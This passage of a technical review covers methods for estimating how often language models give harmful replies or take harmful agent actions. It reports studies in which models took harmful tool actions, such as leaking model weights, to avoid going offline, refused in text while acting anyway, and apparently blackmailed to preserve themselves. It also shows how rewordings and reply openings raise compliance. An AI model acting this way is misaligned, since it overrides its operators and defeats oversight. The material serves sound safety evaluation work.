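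The estimate is unbiased, so it would be right on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can be badly wrong. If the example included a third harmful reply, C, with a probability of 0.0009 under the original model but only 0.0001 under the modified one, the true probability of harm would be 0.001. In 500 samples from the modified model, C would have only a 5% chance of appearing, so about 95% of such tests would give an estimate near 0.0001, ten times too low. If C did appear once, its weight of 9 would raise the estimate to 0.018, 18 times too high.

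The weights vary more for long replies. If the two models' log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.05 per token, the weight of a 300-token reply differs from 1 by a factor of e<sup>15</sup>, or about 3 million. The modified model therefore has to produce harmful replies much more often but otherwise stay close to the original.

On the StrongREJECT requests, Angell and colleagues' estimates from 1,000 weighted replies generally agreed with the rates in 10,000 plain ones. Across their tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling for the same accuracy, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also used harmless but leading questions to test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). With 20 questions for each behaviour and two models, importance sampling was at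 least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

The check becomes weaker as the behaviour becomes rarer, because the plain samples give a less certain reference rate. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 suggest a rate of 0.001, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the plain samples contained no harmful reply. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply in 10,000 samples. If it does, it stays in the comparison with a reference rate ten times too high. At the extreme, they estimated the probability of harm on one request to Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion. This estimate shows that the harmful replies in the sample were very unlikely under Phi-4, but no feasible number of plain samples could rule out likelier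 ones.

An independent test was less encouraging. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling and their own method to Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows estimates averaged over five runs of 1,024 replies, and their error relative to the estimate from 10,000 plain samples.

| Category of request | Harmful replies, plain samples | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble |
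|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% (31% error) | 2.23% (14%) |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% (44%) | 3.19% (16%) |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% (129%) | 0.31% (26%) |

Five runs of plain sampling with the same number of replies would have standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. At these rates, neither method was clearly better than plain sampling, and importance sampling was worse. This is probably because the modified model didn't produce harmful replies much more often than the original. In the disinformation category, only 2.34% of its replies were harmful, slightly fewer than the original model's 2.59%. Importance sampling can't reduce the number of replies needed in that situation. The result probably reflects how the modified model was tuned more than a fault in the estimator, but it shows how much the estimator's performance depends on that tuning.

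Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble method uses only the original, unmodified model. It starts many replies at once, gives each an equal share of the total probability, and has the model extend them all. At set points, it groups unfinished replies that look similar in the model's internal activity. It copies replies in sparsely filled groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the shares so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the sum of the harmful replies' final shares. It is unbiased however the researcher forms the groups, but poor groups make it vary widely between runs. In one test with random groups, 91% of runs found no toxic output.

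That test used a very small model that writes children's stories, and the target was a toxic story. With the best groups, the method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, a much smaller reduction than Angell and colleagues report for theirs. Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by their errors, which range from 1% to 73%. But the reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000 is based on only 13 toxic stories in about a million plain samples. Its standard error is about 28%, too large to distinguish an error of 1% from one of 10%.

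The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, which raised the true rate on one prompt from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, and re-estimated the rate from their existing samples. Importance sampling gave 12.1 in 100,000, while the best weighted-ensemble setting gave 28.5. Importance sampling's modified model had concentrated on the most toxic stories and seldom wrote the milder ones that now counted. A safety team using importance sampling would have to sample again after revising its rubric.

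### Extrapolating between two models

Extrapolation along a path between two models uses the original model and a version that refuses less, but it needs no weights. At every token, the researcher mixes the two models' logits:

mixed logit = α × original logit + (1 − α) × less safe logit

With α = 1 the mixture is the original model, and with α = 0 it is the less safe one. Compliance with harmful requests is common when α is low and becomes rarer as α rises. The researcher samples replies at several values of α where compliance is still frequent enough to count, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, and extends the line to α = 1:

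log<sub>10</sub>(compliance rate) = c + d × α

In a May 2026 test on Qwen3-4B, the line fitted reasonably well wherever the compliance rate was below 50%. The test used harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. Some of these requests got at least one compliant reply in 100,000, and the others got none. The extrapolated rates separated the two groups better than importance sampling did, and as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times more replies.

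The saving in computation is smaller, perhaps 15-fold, because both models have to process every token of a mixed reply. The main result is also an AUROC, so it supports using the method to rank requests but not to estimate their rates. The judge checked for refusals, so the rates measure compliance, not harmful responses.

The straight line is an empirical finding. With 100 replies at each setting, the researcher can count compliance only down to a rate of about 1%. Estimating a rate of one in 100,000 therefore assumes that the line stays straight for another three orders of magnitude.

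The algebra gives reasons to expect errors in both directions. The log-probability of a single fixed reply would change linearly with α if softmax did not rescale the mixed probabilities at every token. This rescaling makes the curve steeper as α approaches 1, so a straight line overestimates the reply's probability. But a behaviour usually includes many different replies, which can make the curve flatter instead.

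For example, suppose a model can comply in two ways, A and B. The less safe version complies in way A half of the time, whereas the original does so once in a million replies. Both comply in way B 10 times in a million. Where compliance is common enough to measure, nearly all of it is A. If we ignore the rescaling, the line therefore predicts a rate of one in a million at α = 1, although the true rate is 11 in a million. The method fails here, as importance sampling did when it missed reply C, because the less safe version misbehaves in a different way from the original.

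### Forecasting across prompts

Even a perfect estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests 25 times each, with rewordings that weren't meant to defeat the safeguards. The estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst of the 25 rewordings.

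The highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked the worst rewordings by sampling replies directly. In 100 replies per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. Most of the effect therefore seems real, although some rewordings were milder than the original. For example, one request described a credit card dispute as a trick to get money back, and its rewording left out the word "trick".

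The risk from a deployed model depends on which prompts people send. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studied a simple version of this problem by estimating how often random prompts from a precisely specified distribution make a particular rare token a small model's greedy next token. It compared the estimates with reference rates from 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4 billion) prompts. Importance sampling, applied here to the prompts instead of the replies, was more accurate than extrapolating from the distribution of the model's logits, and both were better than plain sampling. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, such extrapolation tends to overestimate how often rare events occur, because extreme values are more common in a model's internal activity than the method assumes.

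Jones and colleagues try to forecast the worst prompts in a large deployment from a few hundred test prompts. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled reply to it shows a given behaviour. This is the realized rate that infinitely many samples would give. They then forecast three quantities:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts
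- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above some threshold
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once if the model replies once to each prompt

The aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

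To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to rarer prompts. In terms of the original probabilities, this means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> and the worst in 1,000 has 10<sup>−6</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is as follows:

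| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10<sup>−8</sup> (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>−6</sup> (measured) |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>−4.5</sup>, about 3 in 100,000 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>−3.4</sup>, about 4 in 10,000 (forecast) |

Small errors in the measured values produce larger errors in the forecast. If the second exponent were −6.4 instead of −6, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about five times lower. A fit to ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

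The forecasts require an elicitation probability for every test prompt, and Jones and colleagues use three proxies for it. The first is the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass to compute but excludes every other wording. The second is the probability of a keyword in that sentence, given the prompt and the words before the keyword. It takes just as little computation and gives higher values, but it is calculated as if the model had already written the first part of the sentence. A model that would almost never start the sentence could still give the keyword a probability of 0.9, so this proxy may reflect information the model has learned more than its tendency to produce the sentence. The third is the share of sampled replies that contain the keyword anywhere, which is the most direct measure but takes the most computation.

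Most of the tests used the two proxies that take little compute. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 topics about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Using the fixed sentence, they forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from at most 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

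The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets reduced the error. For a deployment of 10,000 prompts, the average error fell from 2.15 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.29 with 1,000. Forecasts of the behaviour frequency, which used the keyword proxy, were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and forecasts of the aggregate risk were off by about 1.3.

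Jones and colleagues repeated the test with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used 10,000 prompts per topic and sampled 100 replies to each, or 500 when very few prompts produced the keyword. They excluded any topic for which a prompt in an initial set of 100 had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst test prompt was also the worst in deployment. When the true maximum elicitation probability rose above 0.5 in deployment but not in the test set, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

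That is a much smaller error than 1.7, but this test was easier. With 100 replies per prompt, the lowest rate above zero is 0.01, so the sampled rates can vary over only two orders of magnitude, while the probability of a fixed sentence can vary over dozens. The extrapolation was also shorter, to at most 10,000 prompts. In absolute terms, the average error was 0.17 according to the main text and 0.12 according to the appendix, which is not negligible for a quantity between 0 and 1.

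The more important limitation for validating token scores is that these experiments test the tail fit, not the low-compute proxies. They show that the highest elicitation probabilities grow regularly, whether researchers calculate them from a fixed sentence or from samples. They don't show that the prompts most likely to produce the sentence are also the ones that most often produce harmful instructions. To test that, researchers would have to calculate both proxies for the same prompts and compare them. Even the sampled proxy is imperfect, because it counts a refusal that mentions the keyword as useful instructions.

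Jones and colleagues also made forecasts for multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. They varied the system prompt and took the probability of the misaligned option as the elicitation probability. The average absolute error was 0.05 overall, but 0.14 for questions on which no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned option more likely than not. Those are the questions a developer would want forecasts for. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect what the model does in response to open-ended prompts.

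All of these forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts. This assumption is hard to meet, since the rewording results show that prompts with the same meaning can differ a millionfold in risk. People trying to misuse a model will also change their prompts when it refuses.

### Combining and choosing methods

The methods solve different parts of the problem, so researchers can combine them. The tail fit needs an elicitation probability for each test prompt, and importance sampling can supply one that covers all wordings with far fewer replies than plain sampling. Angell and colleagues took a step in this direction. From their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests, they predicted the chance that at least one of n new requests would exceed a risk threshold τ:

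P(worst risk > τ) = 1 − F(τ)<sup>n</sup>

Here F(τ) is the share of test requests with a risk of τ or less. The predictions were close to the results for the remaining 70%. But Angell and colleagues split the rewordings at random, so nearly every new request had several rewordings of the same question in the test set. A stricter check would keep all versions of a question on the same side of the split. Their formula also can't predict a risk higher than any in the test set, because F(τ) is 1 at the highest test risk and the predicted chance of exceeding it is therefore zero. Extending the line through the highest scores, as Jones and colleagues do, avoids that limit.

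| Method | What it needs | Result of the check against samples | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation tree | Next-token probabilities and a judge for short fragments | Spearman correlation of 0.53 to 0.73 | The harmful reply starts with a discarded token, or the harm comes after the eighth token |
| Importance sampling | The model's weights, a less safe version and a judge | Similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer replies in one study, but errors of 31% to 129% in another | The less safe version rarely writes the original's harmful replies |
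| Weighted ensemble | The model's internal activity and a judge | Errors of 14% to 26% in three categories | The groups don't separate promising replies from others |
| Path extrapolation | Both models' logits at every token and a judge | Same AUROC with up to 30 times fewer replies | The logarithm of the rate doesn't follow a straight line |
| Tail forecast | An elicitation probability for each test prompt | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time, for a fixed sentence | Deployment prompts differ from test prompts |

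For a behaviour that occurs in more than about 1% of replies, plain sampling is simpler than any of these methods, and on Liu and colleagues' requests it would have been at least as accurate. For rarer behaviour, it is sensible to check the few prompts with the highest estimates by sampling many replies to each, as Angell and colleagues did with the rewordings. This can confirm the high estimates but not the low ones, which a developer would rely on to call a model safe.

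Most outside researchers can't use these methods on the leading commercial models, because the methods require the model's weights or at least detailed token probabilities. Importance sampling is also harder with reasoning models, because the importance weight has to include the probability of every token in the reasoning, even though the judge may read only the final answer. Long reasoning makes the importance weights more erratic, and outsiders can't calculate them if a company hides the reasoning. Angell and colleagues give the formula for reasoning models but tested only models that answer directly.

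## From stated choices to the actions of agents

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox or a payment system. To use a tool, the model writes a formatted request, called a tool call, which a program carries out. To estimate whether an agent would leak a document, researchers can ask it a short question and compare the probabilities of two answer letters, instead of running it through a whole task. In the best test so far, this method predicted the tool call almost perfectly when the model acted straight after answering, but poorly in more realistic settings.

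### Two stages, one choice and one action

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 252 conflicts, each pairing one of 14 goals with one of 18 harms. In every conflict, the harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal. The goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The harms ranged from sending an outsider an internal meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. They asked the model in a short prompt which outcome it preferred, with one letter for performing the action and another for refusing. Each conflict had ten versions of this prompt, with different questions and both orders of the options.

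The token score d is the logit of the harmful letter minus the logit of the refusal letter. If the model may answer only with one of the two letters, the probability of the harmful choice at temperature τ is

w = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−d/τ</sup>)

Jaipersaud and Creager had the model compare goals with each other and harms with each other, then used its answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. A weighted sum of the two scores explained 56% of the variation in d on conflicts not used in the fit. But choices that follow a consistent pattern don't necessarily govern behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted preference rankings to the choices of seven models. The rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices, but the preferred outcomes did not work as incentives when the models did writing tasks.

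To connect the choice to an action, Jaipersaud and Creager used two stages:

1. The model's answer is a single letter, which the researchers either draw at random according to w (with τ = 0.7) or insert themselves.
2. With that letter still in the conversation, the model must write one of two tool calls. One carries out the harm and the other declines it. The instructions say that the model may follow its earlier answer or reconsider.

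Inserting letters shows what follows a choice that the model would almost never make. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the probability of a harmful action after the harmful letter, and q<sub>0</sub> the probability after the refusal letter. The model can reach a harmful action by either route, so the two probabilities add up:

P(harmful action) = w × q<sub>1</sub> + (1 − w) × q<sub>0</sub> = q<sub>0</sub> + (q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>0</sub>) × w

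This is the same kind of straight line as the one for opening tokens. If q<sub>0</sub> were 0 and q<sub>1</sub> were 1, the action rate would equal w.

The model took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 responses after an inserted harmful letter, and in 71 of 2,520 after an inserted refusal letter. After adjustment for the wording and order of the prompts, q<sub>1</sub> was 0.981 and q<sub>0</sub> was 0.034, which gives

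P(harmful action) = 0.034 + 0.947 × w

A choice probability of 0.60 therefore predicts an action rate of 0.602. The same two constants worked for nearly all conflicts. On conflicts left out of the fit, they reduced the log loss by 0.592, from about 0.69 to about 0.10. Letting the constants vary with the score, the type of goal and the type of harm reduced it by only another 0.013.

The formula also matched the actions that followed 30 randomly drawn letters per conflict. However, the harmful-action rate was close to 0 for 62 conflicts and close to 1 for 135, so only 55 conflicts tested the formula at intermediate rates.

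The constant 0.034 matters most when the harmful choice is rare. If w is one in a million, the formula still predicts a harmful action in 3.4% of runs, nearly all of them after the model has chosen to refuse. A tiny forced-choice probability is therefore evidence of a tiny action rate only if q<sub>0</sub> is also tiny for that conflict. Each conflict had only ten inserted refusals, which is far too few to show that q<sub>0</sub> is tiny.

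Two features of the design make close agreement likely. The researchers drew the letter from a distribution that contained only the two permitted letters, so the model couldn't answer any other way. That letter was then in the model's context when it acted, along with two actions that matched the two options. The result shows that Qwen sticks to a choice already on record, even one that somebody else inserted. Running the second stage on its own would test how Qwen acts when nobody has asked it to choose first, which this result doesn't show.

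### The same conflicts in more realistic settings

Jaipersaud and Creager then turned 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios. The model responded to each scenario with a letter, a sentence saying what it would do next, or a tool call. They also built a simulated mailbox for each conflict, in which the model could make up to 16 tool calls. The first row of the table gives the average probability of each letter. The other rows give the shares of sampled responses or runs, which a judge model labelled.

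| Setting | Harmful action | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, forced choice | 37.5% | 62.5% | Not possible |
| Scenario, one sentence of free text | 47.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| Scenario, one tool call | 73.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Mailbox, messages open and harmful action named | 45.3% | 31.5% | 23.2% |
| Mailbox, messages open | 25.4% | 33.1% | 41.5% |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | 2.8% | 13.0% | 84.2% |

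The forced read can fail on a single conflict much more badly than the averages suggest. In one conflict, the model could avoid ten minutes offline only by sending proprietary model weights to an unauthorised outsider. With the short prompt, the harmful letter had an average probability of 0.84. The scenario presented the same conflict through an accreditation panel that would take the model offline unless it received a restricted file. There, the probability of the harmful letter was below 0.001 in all ten versions of the prompt, yet the model sent the file in all ten free-text responses and all ten tool calls.

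The wording may be partly responsible. The forced-choice prompt described the action as transferring proprietary weights to an unauthorised party. In free text, the model could describe this as sending a file to the panel, although the scenario stated that no outsider was authorised to have it. The free-text prompt also reminded the model that it could refuse or escalate, whereas the tool prompt offered refusal only as a status setting on one of five tools. That difference could explain some of the 26-point rise in harmful actions between free text and tool calls.

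In the mailbox tests, the facts were spread across several of eight messages, and the harmful action required identifiers that appeared only in those messages. In the easiest version, the messages were already open and a note named the harmful action as the only way to preserve the goal. The next version left out the note, so the model had to work out the action. In the hardest version, which is closest to published tests of whether agents resort to blackmail, the model also had to find and open the messages.

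The harmful-action rate fell at each step, to 2.8% in the hardest version. A developer who saw only that number might conclude that the model nearly always refuses, but it refused in only 13.0% of runs. The other 84.2% ended in neither outcome. For example, a model could take a harmless alternative or close the task without noticing the conflict. Very few runs were cut short, since only 15 of 1,880 reached the limit on tool calls or length. Jaipersaud and Creager separate the two causes of a low rate with an identity:

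harmful-action rate = share of runs that reach either outcome × harmful share of those runs

| Mailbox version | Reach either outcome | Harmful share of those | Harmful-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action named | 0.768 | 0.590 | 0.453 |
| Messages open | 0.585 | 0.434 | 0.254 |
| Messages unopened | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.028 |

If a more capable agent resolved every conflict and the harmful share stayed at 0.176, its harmful-action rate would be about six times as high. This is only an illustration, because 25 of the 94 conflicts never reached either outcome in the hardest version, and the model might handle those differently. The fall in the harmful share is also less certain than the fall in the number of resolved runs. The share fell for these 94 conflicts, but the intervals that allow for other goals and harms include no change.

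The judge's labels are also uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 30 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 25. In the version with open messages and no note, the two agreed on only 6 of 10, mainly because the judge had counted polite requests as threats. The 25.4% may therefore be too high.

### Why a ranking can survive when the rates change

Adding the fictional scenario changed the forced-choice scores in a fairly regular way. The line that best fits the 94 conflicts is

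d<sub>scenario</sub> = −7.53 + 1.10 × d<sub>short prompt</sub>

Subtracting about the same amount from every score leaves their order unchanged, but it can change the probabilities enormously:

| Score, short prompt | Probability of harmful choice | Score, scenario | Probability of harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 3.47 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −2.03 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −7.53 | 0.0005 |

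The order is the same in both settings, but rates predicted from the short prompt would be roughly right in the first row and badly wrong in the other two. Real conflicts don't lie exactly on the line. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.69, so if the scores were normally distributed, about one pair of conflicts in four would be in the opposite order in the second set.

This correlation compares one forced read with another, so it doesn't show that either ranks conflicts correctly for tool calls. In the model-weights example, the short prompt predicted the action much better than the forced read that included the scenario. A safety team could reasonably use short prompts to decide which conflicts to simulate first, but it would still have to simulate some of the low-scoring ones to find out what the ranking misses.

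### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Two kinds of generated output can also disagree with each other. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, once as ordinary chat and once with tools available. They used fixed rules to check each tool call for violations such as a missing authorisation. The last column of the table gives the share of requests refused in chat that still led to an unsafe tool call.

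| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all harmful requests | Unsafe tool call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

A score that predicted chat refusals perfectly would therefore have missed many unsafe actions. False alarms can't explain much of this, since the rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests. Differences in wording could explain more, because the prompts with tools also asked for particular tools by name.

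Command R's low figure mostly reflects how seldom the model acted, as with the unopened mailbox. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

A model can even refuse a request in its text while carrying it out with a tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found such cases in all the models it tested. A judge who read only the text would label them as refusals. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring actions directly. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), for example, recorded which tools models chose under pressure.

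### Log-probabilities of everyday habits

The results for the two-stage design look very different from those in *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied how agents carry out ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip or limiting a child's screen time. It described behaviour on 23 dimensions, each with three to five possible labels. One dimension is whether the agent asks the user questions before its first answer, afterwards, both or never. Each of 18 models did 86 tasks three times, with a simulated user and tools for web search and running code. A judge model labelled every run, and the most frequent label on each dimension counted as the tested model's usual behaviour.

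Song and colleagues also tried to predict the usual behaviour of four open-weight models from log-probabilities. They asked each model a general question about each dimension, such as how the assistant responds when the user's requirements conflict, without showing any options. They then scored each label by the average log-probability per token the model assigned to its written definition as a continuation. The highest-scoring label matched the usual behaviour 28.3% of the time. Random answers to a multiple-choice version would have matched about 33.3% of the time, though that figure was calculated for a larger group of 14 models. With only 92 comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance.

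The probe was right for all four models about their use of decorative symbols and when they ask questions. It was wrong for all four on nine other dimensions, including how they handle missing information and whether they cite sources.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

- Jaipersaud and Creager asked about one specific conflict and then had the model act in it. Song and colleagues asked what an assistant does in general and compared the answer with behaviour across 86 tasks.
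- Qwen's answer was in the conversation when it acted. The agents in the everyday tasks had no earlier answer to be consistent with.
- Qwen chose between two letters with the options in view. The habit probe scored whole sentences that the model might never write, so a label could win because its definition was easy to predict.
- Qwen then chose between two prepared actions, while the agents worked over many steps and responded to a user.

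The third difference clearly mattered. When Song and colleagues picked labels by total log-probability instead of the average per token, the two methods agreed on only 30.4% of dimensions. Showing the options also helped. In a multiple-choice questionnaire, the same four models picked their own usual behaviour 45.7% of the time.

That still leaves more than half of the answers wrong, so the format isn't the only problem. The 14 models that took the questionnaire answered 96.4% of the time that they explicitly admit their mistakes when a user points them out, but they did so in only 22.9% of the relevant runs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference, with models' choices in games favouring their own payoff more than their stated priorities predicted. A fairer test of log-probabilities would measure them during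 the tasks, for example when an agent could either ask the user a question or start work.

### Models that reason before they act

With a reasoning model, the probability of an action a depends on which working, or reasoning trace z, the model happens to write first:

P(a | x) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z | x) × P(a | x, z)

Researchers estimate this sum by sampling traces and averaging the action's probability over them. Suppose half of an agent's traces mention a rule against sharing files, and the probability of a harmful tool call after these traces is 0.01. The other half mainly discuss a deadline, and the probability after them is 0.95. The overall rate is 0.48, but a score computed after a single trace will be either 0.01 or 0.95.

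In this example, averaging the probabilities over ten traces gives a standard error of about 0.15, and counting the harmful actions in ten complete runs gives about 0.16. Generating the traces takes most of the computation in either case, so reading the probabilities saves almost no computation. Token scores therefore lose most of their main advantage over sampling when the trace decides the action.

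A reasoning trace often determines whether a model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and five replies after each trace, then scored each reply's compliance from 0 to 1. For all four models, scores varied less among replies that followed the same trace than across traces. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation after a fixed trace was only 0.003. When scores vary this little after a fixed trace, 25 replies from five traces contain little more information than five replies, one from each trace.

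Small differences in the wording of a reasoning trace can change whether a model complies with a harmful request. One prompt asked how to commit identity theft with stolen credit cards. When the researchers made a distilled Llama model begin its trace by trying to work out how someone might do this, the average compliance score over 15 continuations was 0.98. When the trace began by noting that someone was asking how to do it, the score was 0. *Thought Branches* (2025) also argues for resampling in a scenario where models appear to blackmail people to preserve themselves, because a single trace is not enough to interpret a model's behaviour.

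Researchers can also calculate scores partway through a trace, in two ways. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) resamples the rest of the trace from chosen points, much as Bigelow and colleagues did with GPT-3.5's replies, to estimate what the model will eventually answer. A forced read at the same point estimates what the model would answer if it had to stop thinking immediately. This takes far less computation but may predict the eventual answer poorly.

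*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) used forced reads to track GPT-OSS-20B's choices in a simple game. The model moved left, right, up or down on a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At up to 80 points in each trace, the researchers added text to make the model answer and compared the probabilities of the four moves. Over 1,276 decisions, the move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 in the final quarter. The last read matched the actual move every time.

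Some of this rise is inevitable, because the researchers tracked the probability of whichever move the model eventually made. Even with perfect forecasts of a coin toss, the probability of the winning side rises from 0.5 to 1. The rise therefore doesn't show whether the early reads were well calibrated. Testing that would require a calibration curve that also includes the moves the model didn't make.

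Other figures suggest that early probabilities are poor guides to single decisions. Before any reasoning, the eventual move had an average probability of 0.66 when it was "right" but only 0.14 when it was "up" or "down", so the model seems to prefer "right" at the start. The preferred move changed an average of six times before it settled, typically about halfway through the trace. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move had an 8.9% chance of changing again.

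The reads also respond strongly to the latest text. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to some traces saying that the second most likely move was correct. When the model eventually made a different move, the forced read switched to the suggested move every time if the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Qwen followed an inserted letter in much the same way.

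Late reads are more accurate, but by then the model has written most or all of its reasoning, and generating the action takes only a few more tokens. Late reads could still be useful for stopping an agent before it acts, but estimating how often it will act requires averaging over many traces.

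## From compliance to actual harm

Even a score that predicted compliance perfectly would not measure how much harm a model causes. As in the earlier lock-picking example, the harm also depends on how good the reply is, what the reader does with it and what the reader could have done without it.

### The chain as a product of probabilities

A request leads to harm because of a model only if all of these things happen: the model doesn't refuse, it attempts the task, the content is correct and specific, someone can and does use it, and the result is worse than it would have been without the model. The probability of the whole chain is a product in which each factor is conditional on everything before it:

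P(harm due to the model) = P(no refusal) × P(attempt | no refusal) × P(usable content | attempt) × P(use | usable content) × P(worse than without the model | use)

The first two factors multiply to the compliance rate. An opening-token score is mainly evidence about the first.

The table shows a hypothetical case in which a million people ask each of two models for help defrauding someone. None of the numbers are measurements.

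| Step | Model A: probability | Model A: requests left | Model B: probability | Model B: requests left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't refuse | 0.60 | 600,000 | 0.40 | 400,000 |
| It attempts the task | 0.50 | 300,000 | 0.75 | 300,000 |
| The content is correct and specific | 0.05 | 15,000 | 0.60 | 180,000 |
| Someone uses it | 0.01 | 150 | 0.01 | 1,800 |
| The result is worse than without the model | 0.02 | 3 | 0.20 | 360 |

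Both models comply with 30% of the requests, but model B leads to 120 times as many frauds. Model B also refuses more often, so a refusal score would make it look safer. The quality of B's answers accounts for a factor of 12. The other factor of 10 comes from the last row, because A's few usable answers contain little that a fraudster couldn't have found elsewhere. A researcher comparing different kinds of request would also have to weight each harmful event by its severity.

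Multiplying averages from different groups of people gives the wrong answer. Suppose 1% of the people asking are serious and the rest are curious. The serious ones reword their requests until something works, so the model complies with 90% of them and with 30% of the others. Overall compliance is 30.6%, and multiplying that by 1% gives an estimate that 0.31% of all requests come from a serious person who gets an answer. The true figure is 0.9%, about three times as high. Refusals also protect less against people who keep trying. If a model complies with 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

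The later factors are usually much harder to estimate than the first. If a developer knows the refusal rate to within a few percentage points but the last two factors only to within an order of magnitude, a more accurate refusal score will hardly improve the estimate of harm.

### Replies that neither refuse nor help

The share of non-refusing replies with harmful content can depend heavily on how the reply opens. Wang and colleagues gave the base version of Olmo-3-7B 200 unsafe prompts, supplied different opening words, and sampled eight replies to each prompt. WildGuard labelled refusal and harmful content separately. With no supplied opening, 62% of non-refusing replies were harmful. The share was 69% when the reply began with a space and "Okay", but 1% when it began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", after which the model tended to reason about the request before responding. The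 share was 77% with "Sure," and 89% with "How".

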